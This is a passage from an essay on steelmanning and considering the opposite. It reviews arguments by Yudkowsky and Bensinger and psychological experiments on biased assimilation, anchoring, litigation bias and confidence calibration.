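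His advice is compatible with what he wrote in 2008. The person arguing about the saltshaker already knows the answer, and wants to learn which kinds of argument can lead to a false conclusion. In terms of the table, she is trying to reduce her chance of finding a false view convincing, which would make her later steelmen more informative. A steelman can't provide this training by itself, because the person doesn't yet know whether the opposing view is true.

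Yudkowsky has also outlined an exercise in which people argue for an assigned conclusion whose truth isn't obvious, then stop and try to find out whether it is true, noticing how the two activities differ. He offers his own childhood as the evidence that such practice works. A reader of the 2008 post feared that a habit of arguing for falsehoods would instead make people better at convincing themselves of them.

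### Expecting to lose confidence

People who recommend steelmanning as a cure for overconfidence expect it to lower confidence. An ideal reasoner couldn't expect this. Suppose Ruth is 90% confident that the limit won't work, and her steelman has a 60% chance of succeeding if it does work and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Overall, she has a 15% chance of succeeding, which should take her confidence down to 60%. She has an 85% chance of failing, which should take it up to 95.3%. The average of what she expects is

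0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 95.3% = 90%,

which is where she started. The same holds for any other numbers. Yudkowsky calls this rule conservation of expected evidence. A reasoner can expect an investigation to change her mind, but she can't expect it to change her mind in a particular direction on average, because she would then have reason to move that way already.

Real people are not ideal reasoners, so someone's confidence may drop predictably when she steelmans. Under the rule, a predictable drop means that something is wrong with either her earlier belief or her later one, but the rule doesn't determine which. She may have been overconfident before, or the exercise may make her take the opposing arguments too seriously.

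Someone who steelmans could keep records to check whether it makes her confidence more accurate. Suppose she steelmans the opposing view on forty beliefs, each of which she holds with 90% confidence, and her average confidence falls to 75%. If about thirty of the beliefs turn out to be true, she was overconfident and steelmanning corrected her. If about thirty-six do, her original confidence was right and steelmanning made her underconfident.

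Even in the first case, she could stop steelmanning and write down 75% whenever she feels 90% sure. Steelmanning is worthwhile only if it helps her identify which beliefs to doubt. For example, her confidence might fall to 60% on twenty of the forty beliefs and stay at 90% on the rest, and twelve of the first group and eighteen of the second might turn out to be true. Writing 75% for all forty would have matched the overall share that were true but missed the difference between the two groups.

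Nor does confidence always drop, as Perkins found when he prompted students for opposing arguments.

### Answering an argument nobody made

One complaint is that steelmanning misses the real opposing view, since people are often wrong about what their opponents think. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger argues that what someone believes is a factual question, and that steelmanning replaces it with a game of awarding points fairly to each side. If an opponent has made a mistake, swapping his belief for a better one makes the mistake harder to notice. Bensinger thinks steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but shouldn't be standard practice in arguments. He would rather people try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test, by which he means describing the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, without imitating their jargon.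 He also wants them to look for "cruxes", the points that would change one or both of their minds.

He quotes two people who dislike being steelmanned or seeing it done. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky wrote that if the other person has a good argument, the steelman is usually weaker than the original, and if they don't, pretending they do is false. He thinks steelmanning is for people who have met only a garbled version of an idea. Someone who knows quantum mechanics only from the New Age author Deepak Chopra should imagine what an intelligent physicist might mean, so that they don't feel clever for rejecting nonsense. In a respectful conversation, Yudkowsky would offer a steelman only to make his own assumptions clear, or to accept the other person's conclusion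 for a different reason. He would also be ready to hear that the other person's original reason matters to what comes next.

The steelmanner's values can also distort the result. A commenter on a related LessWrong post imagined two people who favour different policies because they care about different things. One tries to steelman the other's policy by arguing that it serves his own goal, finds that it serves that goal badly, and considers the matter closed. Ruth, who cares about injuries, might similarly build the best case that the speed limit would prevent them. But some supporters may mainly want a quieter street where they can hear each other talk. Her steelman would address whether the limit reduces injuries, but it would leave out one of the main reasons for the town to adopt it.

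The post where that comment appeared makes a harsher charge, that steelmanning can be an especially insidious form of strawmanning. Its author grants that steelmanning is polite and often saves time in shallow disagreements, but sees a problem in long arguments between people with very different worldviews. The listener hears an argument that seems stupid to him, assumes he misheard, and politely substitutes a better one. But he has probably already considered the best arguments he can think of and found them unconvincing, so he ends up "charitably" assuming that his opponent is making one of those. If the opponent insists on the original argument, the listener thinks less of him for preferring it. Had the listener rudely called the original argument stupid, the opponent could have explained why it wasn't.

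The author adds that a listener may also replace an argument he finds offensive with a milder one for the same position. The milder argument may support only a weaker conclusion, which is easier for him to forget.

Several readers answered that a proper steelman needs the other person's approval. The author replied that asking for approval doesn't solve the problem. He described exchanging hundreds of emails over several months with someone who kept proposing inaccurate versions of his position. This is one participant's account of a bitter dispute, so it shows only that the problem can occur. His argument also depends on the listener having already thought of everything they can. That may be true late in a long debate, but it wasn't true of Perkins's students, who found more opposing arguments once an interviewer asked for them.

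Some replies to Bensinger defend steelmanning in conversation well. One commenter argued about free will with a religious man for over an hour. The man finally said that the commenter had to be right in some sense, since humans have free will although God knows the future. The religious man had objected only to misleading wording. If he had offered his religious version of the commenter's view at the start, they could have spent the hour on their real disagreements. The commenter thinks that understanding someone always involves translating their ideas into your own terms, and that you should keep track of where the translation fits worst. If someone talks about "cake" but keeps saying she puts it in her purse, it is better to wonder what she means by the word than to take it literally.

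Another commenter gave an example of how this goes wrong. Alice says that it is raining. Bob tries to interpret her generously and suggests that she means some kind of precipitation, possibly from the sky, or perhaps that the weather is unpleasant for walking. Alice means only that it is raining, so Bob's effort takes him further from a plain statement that he could have believed.

### Which objections apply to one's own beliefs

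The complaints from Karnofsky and Bensinger are mostly about conversation. Misrepresenting an opponent wastes his time and gives you false beliefs about him, but you may still learn something about the subject. In remarks that Bensinger collects, Yudkowsky approves of looking for better arguments because they might exist, but says "don't drag the other person into it". Bensinger agreed with a commenter that a good treatment of any question should cover the strong considerations on both sides, whoever thought of them. So his dispute with Davis, who calls steelmanning normal, is narrower than their titles suggest. Addison's advice to understand people first and steelman afterwards is a similar compromise, which a reviewer summed up as using the Ideological Turing Test in public and steelmanning in private.

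The compromise works less well when the private steelman lacks something that real opponents know. Suppose Ruth tries to build a case for the limit and fails. Suppose also that she had a 90% chance of succeeding if the limit works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her failure should then lower her belief that it works from 10% to about 1%. But she may know so little about road safety that her chance of succeeding was only 20% even if the limit works, in which case her belief should fall only to about 9%. If she overestimates how well she can argue the other side, she will become almost certain, without good reason, that the limit doesn't work. Mill's condition that people hear opposing arguments from those who believe them guards against this mistake.

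Yudkowsky's objections, by contrast, are about private belief, and they matter less for groups. He later added a note to his 2008 post about a critic who had argued that devil's advocacy is mainly a social practice, and admitted that he hadn't been thinking about that side of it. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes the practice as a formal check on a group's unity, in which someone argues against the dominant view whether or not anybody believes the opposing one. Ellerman (2025), in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, argues that built-in opposition, as in courts and parliaments, can lead to better decisions. This can work even if the advocate learns nothing. A barrister may leave court with her beliefs unchanged after giving the jury a reason it would otherwise have missed.

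One of Bensinger's readers took the social argument further and advised people not to steelman much on complicated questions. The reader argues that nobody has time to explore every argument on every side, so each person should adopt the view that seems likeliest, look mainly for arguments in its favour, and then debate with able people who have looked for arguments on other sides. Like traders who specialise, they would together explore more than if each had tried to cover both sides. The reader recommends written debates, which give people time to check facts, and repeating a debate so that people can use the replies they thought of too late. The plan depends on people meeting such opponents and giving way to their better arguments, because someone who talks mostly to allies would be left with arguments for only one side.

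## Effects on how fairly people weigh evidence

Perkins's students found more opposing arguments when an interviewer asked for them, but counting arguments doesn't measure how much weight people give them. To study that, psychologists show the same evidence to people who disagree about a question and check whether both sides judge it by the same standard.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1979. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, they picked 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The studies used different methods: one compared neighbouring states with and without the penalty, and the other followed murder rates over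 time. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a difference in quality between the methods can't explain what they found.

The students rated how well each piece of research had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the research that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 and the opposing research −1.6, while opponents gave the same two −2.1 and −0.3. After reading everything, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. Frenkel and Stark (2015), in *Improving Lawyers’ Judgment*, a review of research on bias in legal disputes, call this a classic case of biased assimilation.

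The evidence for the gap in ratings is stronger than the evidence for the change in views. Online participants who followed the same procedure in 2014 produced a very similar gap. But the Stanford students estimated how much their own views had changed, and people may be poor judges of that. Researchers who compared people's views before and after they read mixed evidence have rarely found that the two sides moved further apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that such polarisation occurs but is infrequent. They distinguish it from a less worrying change, in which someone who starts out neutral adopts a moderate opinion.

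Some of the gap in ratings may be justified, though the ratings don't show how much. A supporter who already has good evidence for deterrence has some reason to suspect research that finds no deterrent effect.

### Imagining the opposite result

Five years later, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a remedy in *Considering the opposite*. They again gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposing results, this time in three groups, each with 20 people from each side. The first group got no special instructions. The experimenters told the second to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", and the third to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same high or low rating "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue".

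Frenkel and Stark report that people asked to be objective became just as polarised as those given no instructions. People who imagined the opposite result polarised significantly less.

Ruth could have used this question when she read her two reports on speed limits. But the exercise covers only a late step in her steelman, holding the two cases to the same standard. Participants in the experiment didn't repair arguments or look for new evidence.

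The other experiment examined how people check their impressions of someone's personality. If you suspect that a new colleague is outgoing, you might ask only about parties she has enjoyed, and most people could give answers that seem to confirm your suspicion. The two experiments had 150 participants in total. Lord and colleagues either explicitly told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, these prompts corrected bias better than asking people to be fair.

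The comparison with the request for fairness also helps address the common worry that participants guess what the experimenter wants and supply it. Telling people to be unbiased makes the experimenter's aim much more obvious than asking them about imaginary results. If participants had only wanted to please, the request should have worked at least as well as the question.

Daniel Laughlin followed up the 1984 result in a 2001 dissertation at American University, using views on capital punishment and on technology in education. According to Frenkel and Stark, the instruction to consider the opposite had a significant effect on the education question but not on capital punishment, the original topic. That doesn't refute the 1984 result, but it is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

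Even if the result is reliable, it concerns fairness, not accuracy. The experimenters invented the research on the death penalty, so the experiment couldn't test whether the people who polarised less ended up closer to the truth about deterrence.

### Why asking for fairness does so little

Lord and colleagues trace several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe. They say the philosopher Francis Bacon was the first to notice this failure. If it does cause the biases, someone can sincerely try to be fair and still go wrong, because trying harder doesn't bring the missing possibility to mind the way asking about it directly does.

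People can also be unfair while feeling thorough. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and then judge them to be weaker. Someone who does this will remember examining the opposing argument carefully but won't notice the objections she failed to raise against the argument she liked, so a request to be fair gives her no reason to look for them.

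Telling people about their bias doesn't help much. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe earlier work in which two of them told participants in a mock lawsuit that people in their position overestimate the strength of their own case. The warning didn't reduce the bias or make the two sides more likely to settle. Participants now expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

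### The price of an old Opel

Other psychologists have tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, even when they know it is arbitrary. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a seemingly random number from a wheel of fortune, then asked what percentage of the UN's members were African. People who saw 65 answered 45% on average, and people who saw 10 answered 25%. Later researchers found that neither warnings nor a prize for the best estimate removed the effect.

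Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether considering counterarguments changes experts' estimates. An experimenter posing as a customer took a dented ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and car dealers, all with more than five years' experience. He told half of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the rest about 5,000, then asked each whether that figure was too high or too low. Half the experts in each group then estimated the car's value straight away. He told the other half that a friend doubted the figure, and asked them what argued against it before they gave their estimates.

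| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 marks | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Asked what argues against the price | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Arguing against the customer's price reduced the gap by two-thirds. The reduction was statistically significant, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only 15 experts.

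It is less clear that the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert thought that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and charge 4,500 for it. The experts who gave arguments were closer to 3,300 on average than those who didn't, whichever price they had heard. But among those who heard the high price, the experts who argued against it were further from 4,500 than those who didn't argue.

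Mussweiler and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment that suggests why the exercise works. They asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election, and how likely the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine was to be nominated as a candidate. The students first compared each probability with a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the events would happen, others listed three that they wouldn't, and the rest listed none.

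Arguing for an event raised the students' estimates and arguing against it lowered them, whichever figure they had seen. Students who saw 80% and argued against an event even gave lower estimates, relative to the average for that question, than students who saw 20% and argued for it. With about ten students in each condition, this difference could easily be chance, but it fits the simple explanation that thinking of reasons pushes a judgment in their direction.

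If so, considering the opposite helps people who already lean too far one way but can harm people who don't. Mussweiler and colleagues warn in a note that the strategy can distort an accurate judgment. They still think it is easier than deliberately adjusting an estimate to correct for bias, which requires knowing the bias's direction and size.

### A suspect and a witness

People often commit themselves to an answer before all the evidence is in, and considering the opposite can reduce some of the bias this causes. Barbara O'Brien (2009), whose experiments Frenkel and Stark describe, gave college students the first half of a police file on a home invasion and shooting. It contained weak circumstantial evidence against a man called Bill Briggs. Some students then had to say who had probably done it and why. The second half added more evidence against Briggs, but also strong reasons to doubt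 his guilt. At the end, both groups still favoured Briggs as the culprit, but the students who had named a suspect favoured him more strongly, remembered the facts as more consistent with his guilt, and proposed more lines of investigation focused on him.

O'Brien then repeated the experiment with students who had to name a suspect and also explain why he might be innocent. These students were less biased than those who had only explained why they suspected him. They were no more biased than students who hadn't named a suspect at all, and just as willing to look for evidence that he was innocent.

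So the exercise removed the extra bias that came from taking a position early, but it didn't make the students fairer than those who had waited. Ruth has already told the council what she thinks, so she may gain from explaining why she could be wrong. A colleague who hasn't decided might do just as well by reading both reports before picking a side.

Working judges gained less. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) sent an imaginary assault case to professional judges at Swedish municipal courts and to lay judges, the ordinary citizens who sit alongside them. One witness had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking, and the researchers asked how much this counted against his credibility. Some of the judges first had to list reasons why it would and why it wouldn't.

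Replies came from 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges. Among the professional judges, 76% of those who answered without writing reasons considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 79% of those who wrote reasons first. Seven of the 143 who wrote no reasons thought the conviction was clearly or strongly to the witness's disadvantage, but none of the 96 who wrote reasons did. From these figures, Zenker and colleagues calculated an 87% probability that writing reasons led professional judges to give the conviction less weight, which they call weak evidence. Lay judges gave the conviction more weight to begin with, so they had more room to change. Yet 63% of them considered it irrelevant without writing reasons and 61% after writing them, and the corresponding probability was only 38%.

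Any technique would have had difficulty showing a benefit in this experiment, because most of the judges dismissed the conviction from the start. Replying was also voluntary, and fewer judges replied when they had to write reasons, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. And the researchers didn't decide in advance what the right answer was. They counted judges as less biased if they gave the conviction less weight, so a judge with good reason to distrust an arms trafficker would count as more biased than one who ignored the conviction.

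The task may also explain the small effect. The car experts argued only against the price they had heard, while the judges gave reasons on both sides. If listing reasons shifts a judgment toward the side they support, a balanced list should shift it less.

### Litigants who listed their own weaknesses

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested whether considering the opposite would help people settle lawsuits. They paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 suit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony and predicted what a real judge had awarded after reading those pages. The experimenters rewarded accurate predictions. The students didn't know that the judge had awarded $30,560.

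Each pair then had 30 minutes to reach a settlement. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that passed without a settlement, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied. The results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class.

Before negotiating, about half the pairs read that disputants often don't think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and are then surprised when the judge's ruling is worse than they expected. The experimenters asked these students to list the weaknesses in their own case.

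| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

These effects are large for such a short exercise. In *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012) call the exercise one of the few effective ways to reduce this bias, but note that people can use it only after a dispute has arisen.

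The list removed the students' overall bias toward their own side, but individual pairs still disagreed widely. The published standard errors imply that the gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions had a standard deviation of about $29,000 among pairs who made lists, compared with about $20,000 among the others. In the pairs who made lists, the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to make the higher prediction. A defendant who expects to pay more than the plaintiff expects to receive will find it easy to settle. The result is good evidence that the students as a group weighed the file more evenly, but it doesn't show that each student's prediction was closer to the judge's award.

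Besides being asked for a list, plaintiffs were also told that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that awards are often higher than defendants expect. Frenkel and Stark reproduce a longer version of the instructions, which they consider highly suggestive, that also gave the usual gap between the two sides' predictions, about $20,000. A student could have just adjusted his prediction in the direction indicated. The list probably mattered, since telling people about the bias alone had failed before, but the experiment doesn't separate the list's effect from the hint's.

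A larger experiment supports the finding about predictions. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent one side of a simulated personal injury case, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their case. This reduced the bias in their predictions of what a judge would award, even among students with a strong dislike of ambiguity. But it didn't stop them from thinking that a settlement favourable to their client was fair. Listing weaknesses may therefore help Ruth estimate how many injuries the speed limit would prevent, but have little effect on her opinion about whether it is fair to drivers.

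The exercise did less for lawyers with real cases. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 trial lawyers to state a minimum goal for one of their own cases and estimate their chances of achieving it. Half listed reasons they might fail before estimating, and the rest did so afterwards. The lawyers who listed reasons first did not make significantly more accurate estimates. The researchers suggested that people resist such exercises more when they are more invested in the outcome. Frenkel and Stark object that both groups listed reasons and only the timing differed, but this objection is weak because a list written after an estimate can't have influenced it unless the lawyers read ahead.

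### Building the other side's case instead

Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues also had disputants write an essay presenting the other side's point of view, which is much closer to steelmanning. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, which draws on an interview with Loewenstein, reports that this "didn't work", while listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit". "Helped a bit" is surprisingly modest, given that only one pair in 23 failed to settle after that exercise. The article gives no figures for the essay, so writing one may have left the bias unchanged or made it worse.

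An essay like this could easily leave the underlying bias in place. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. In earlier experiments with the same lawsuit, students who read the file before learning which side they were on showed no such bias. Those who knew their side from the start had apparently favoured it as they read. A plaintiff who has read the file this way can summarise the defendant's arguments well and still give them too little weight.

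Football fans behaved similarly. In *Social Prediction and the “Allegiance Bias”*, Markman and Hirt (2002) had people read about an upcoming game between Notre Dame and the University of Miami, then explain how one of the teams might win. People who supported neither team came to favour the team whose win they had explained, but fans favoured their own team even after explaining how the other could win. According to Frenkel and Stark, fans were less biased when they had to justify their predictions to people whose loyalties they didn't know.

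Building the opposing case has worked in some experiments. Craig Anderson found in the early 1980s that people were less likely to cling to a discredited belief if they worked out how the opposite could be true. But Frenkel and Stark class this among the results in which people had no strong motive to believe either side. The neutral football watchers had no such motive either. The evidence is limited, but explaining the other side seems to influence people with little at stake much more than it influences litigants and fans.

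It is puzzling that an essay should do worse than a list, since Frenkel and Stark's review suggests that an alternative seems more likely to people the more elaborately they explain it. There are two possible explanations, though both are guesses. The essay may let people avoid questioning their own case. A plaintiff can write out everything the defendant would say and still believe that his own arguments are better, but he can't list the weaknesses in his own arguments without lowering his opinion of at least some of them. Difficulty might also matter. The same review describes an experiment in which asking people for as many as ten alternative outcomes backfired, apparently because they found it hard. Someone who struggles to write his opponent's essay could likewise conclude that his opponent has little to say.

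Finding faults in one's own case has worked better so far than building the other side's. It reduced bias in two experiments with simulated lawsuits, and a similar exercise helped O'Brien's students, although it didn't help the lawyers with real cases. Building the other side's case has mainly helped people who weren't attached to a side, and most people who steelman a view they reject are attached to one. Ruth could do both by writing the best case for the speed limit and then listing the faults in her own case. One fault is that the report she accepted covers only a year, and she could write an excellent steelman without mentioning that report.

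## Effects on confidence and calibration

People are usually more confident than their accuracy justifies. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites earlier experiments in which people who said they were 90% sure were right only about 75% of the time, and people who said they were certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Building the opposing case might correct this overconfidence, but it might also make people underconfident, so a useful measure has to penalise both errors.

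### When lower confidence helps

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, measures how close a person's stated probabilities are to the outcomes. For a single claim, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A person's overall score is the average over many claims, and lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is false. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 or 0.64.

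Suppose Ruth holds a whole class of claims about local policy at 90%, and steelmanning the other side lowers her to 80% on all of them. If a share q of the claims are true, her expected scores are

at 90%: 0.01q + 0.81(1 − q) = 0.81 − 0.80q

at 80%: 0.04q + 0.64(1 − q) = 0.64 − 0.60q

The second score is lower when 0.20q is less than 0.17, so the drop helps her only if she is right less than 85% of the time (q < 0.85).

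| Share of the claims that are true | Expected score at 90% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Lowering confidence improves accuracy only if the share of claims that are true is below the midpoint between the old confidence and the new one. If someone states probability p for claims of which a share q are true, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on p, so she scores better with whichever p is closer to q. Larger drops therefore need more overconfidence to justify them. Falling from 90% to 60% helps only someone who is right less than 75% of the time. The father whose confidence that vaccines don't cause autism fell from 97% to 70% would benefit from making the same change on similar claims only if more than 16.5%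 of them were false, which is unlikely for claims that large studies support so well.

### Reasons against an answer

Koriat and colleagues tested whether listing reasons improves calibration. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers first answered ten questions in the ordinary way, stating how likely each answer was to be correct. For another ten, they had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing, and rate how strong each reason was. They spent about three minutes on each question.

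Among the 68 people with usable answers, average confidence fell from 72.0% without the lists to 69.7% with them, while the share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Someone who guesses at random and always says 50% scores 0.25, so without the lists people barely did better than chance.

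Nearly two-thirds of the fall in overconfidence came from people getting more answers right, though that increase was small enough to be due to chance. An improvement makes sense, because people listed their reasons before committing to an answer. Someone who steelmans a view she already rejects has committed to an answer before she starts.

In the second experiment, which is closer to hers, Koriat and colleagues had 200 new volunteers choose an answer and then write one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. The calibration score in the table is the part of the Brier score that measures how far confidence departs from the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, so a score of zero is perfect.

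| What people wrote | Overconfidence without → with reasons | Calibration score without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 → 2.8 points | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made almost no difference, presumably because people think of them anyway. Among people who wrote only one or two reasons, calibration improved by a statistically significant amount only in those who wrote a contradicting reason. Their improvement was modest, and their drop in overconfidence could have been due to chance.

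Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons help, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Calibration improved by 0.006 both for people who wrote a contradicting reason and for people who wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason. Only the first improvement was statistically significant, which doesn't show that the first exercise works better. However, a further group of 44 people, who gave one reason for each answer before choosing, showed no improvement. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people who wrote both kinds of reason often used the contradicting one only to qualify the supporting one. Someone who writes out her own case before the steelman could easily do the same.

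People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people asked for contradicting reasons, 11 wrote mostly supporting ones. The researchers excluded those 11 from the main analysis, but the improvement remained significant when they were included.

A more serious problem for steelmanning is that people don't seem to revise their confidence in proportion to the strength of the new reasons. In the first experiment, volunteers were more confident in an answer when they had rated their first reason for it as strong (a correlation of 0.66), but their confidence was unrelated to how strong they rated their first reason against it (−0.02) or their first reason for the other answer (0.00). So the exercise seems to have made people a little less sure of their answers in general, but not especially of those with the strongest reasons against them.

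### What people know they don't know

People can also be overconfident because they forget how much evidence they are missing. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous, 1993) describes an experiment in which Stuart Oskamp had people read a case study in four parts and answer questions after each. They grew more confident as they read, but not significantly more accurate. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident. Someone who reads widely to build a steelman could likewise become more confident about the subject without becoming more accurate.

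In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues compared two remedies for overconfidence. They gave 254 people in California eight general-knowledge questions with four possible answers each. After choosing an answer, one group wrote two reasons for answers they had rejected. Another group wrote two things they didn't know that would have helped them choose. Asked which of four cars has the largest engine, someone in this second group might write that she doesn't know whether one of them is a saloon.

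| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

Arguing for a rejected answer helped people get more answers right, probably because some of them realised that another answer was better and switched. It didn't lower their confidence. The improved accuracy reduced overconfidence, but the reduction was just short of statistical significance. Listing missing information did lower confidence, and the reduction in overconfidence was statistically significant.

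In a second experiment, 250 people from an online panel answered questions with two possible answers. Arguing for the answer they had rejected reduced overconfidence only from 4.5 points to 3.4, which could be due to chance, and didn't increase the share of correct answers. Listing missing information reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. The difference between the two exercises wasn't statistically significant, so it is too early to say that one works better.

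Listing missing information cut people's overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8 on subjects where they were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, but made little difference where they were well calibrated or underconfident. So it seems to have helped people work out which beliefs to doubt, though the evidence for the difference between subjects is borderline. There was no such pattern when people argued for the answer they had rejected.

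Ruth could easily add this exercise to her steelman. She might write that she doesn't know how fast people drive through the centre now, or how many minor injuries go unreported. Either fact could support her position. But Walters and colleagues point out that people can list only the gaps they recognise, so the exercise should be less useful to someone who doesn't know which facts matter.

All of this evidence comes from trivia tests, and a poor score on such a test need not mean that someone has reasoned badly. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, asked several dozen people three questions, one of which was whether Rome or Madrid has more people. They were 64% confident on average, but only 44% of their answers were right. Many people would sensibly guess Rome, which is wrong. A test full of such questions will make rational people look overconfident and any exercise that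 lowers confidence look helpful.

Dorst gives a purer example, in which an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it 100 times. You should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads, but either all or none will, so you are certain to be badly calibrated. Opinions on a disputed subject can be correlated in the same way, since a person who trusts one misleading source may be wrong about twenty things at once.

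This objection applies to some of the experiments more than others. Koriat and colleagues used some questions that only about a third of earlier participants had got right, so most people must have found the wrong answer more convincing. Walters and colleagues worried that their first set of questions was unusually hard, so they drew the second set at random from a database of more than 778,000. People were only about 5 points overconfident on the random questions to begin with, compared with 23.5 on the first set, which left much less overconfidence for any exercise to correct.

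### Other ways things could turn out

Stephen Hoch's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Accuracy in Predicting Personal Events* (1985) tested business students' predictions about their own job prospects rather than their answers to trivia questions. The students tended to overestimate how well they would do, but those who considered how things could turn out differently made more accurate predictions. This is relevant to steelmanning because the students wanted a particular answer, as people usually do when they reject a view. But it doesn't show that the exercise works whenever people care about the outcome. The trial lawyers in *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 2010) also predicted events that mattered to them, and listing reasons they might fail didn't significantly improve their forecasts.

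Considering an alternative can help even if it isn't the opposite of what one believes. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, showed 307 students the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a questionnaire, so the files showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then had to imagine a link and explain it, while others had to explain one relationship and then a different one.

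The students rated the real relationship between risk-taking and firefighting ability from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). The average rating was 10.1 among those who had explained only why risk-takers make better firefighters, 5.9 among those who had explained only why they make worse ones, and 8.2 among those who had explained nothing. Giving a second explanation removed the bias, and every group that did so averaged between 8.2 and 8.9. It made no difference whether the second explanation was for the opposite relationship or for no relationship.

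In a second experiment, 548 students read about an upcoming match between two fictional high-school football teams. Students who explained how one team could win convincingly came to favour that team. This bias disappeared among students who then explained how the same team could win narrowly, even though they had never argued for the other team and still remembered more facts in favour of the first. Hirt and Markman think that a second explanation shows people that the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, and that they then consider further possibilities on their own. A third experiment found that the alternative has to seem plausible for this to work.

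This suggests that Ruth could start by explaining how the speed limit might reduce deaths but not minor injuries, or work only near schools, rather than with the best case for it. She may find these possibilities easier to take seriously than the claim she has publicly opposed.

But Hirt and Markman first created the bias they removed. The students had no stake in firefighting, and they believed in a link only because an experimenter had just asked them to explain it. The second explanation did no more than bring their estimates back to the level of students who had explained nothing. Those students estimated a correlation of 0.32 between risk-taking and success, though the files showed none. They may have been drawing on sensible beliefs about firefighters, but there is no sign that the exercise improved the opinions people arrived with. It also did not change how confident students were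 in their ratings.

### Why twelve reasons can do less than three

*Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments in which asking people for more reasons against a belief removed or reversed the benefit of thinking of such reasons.

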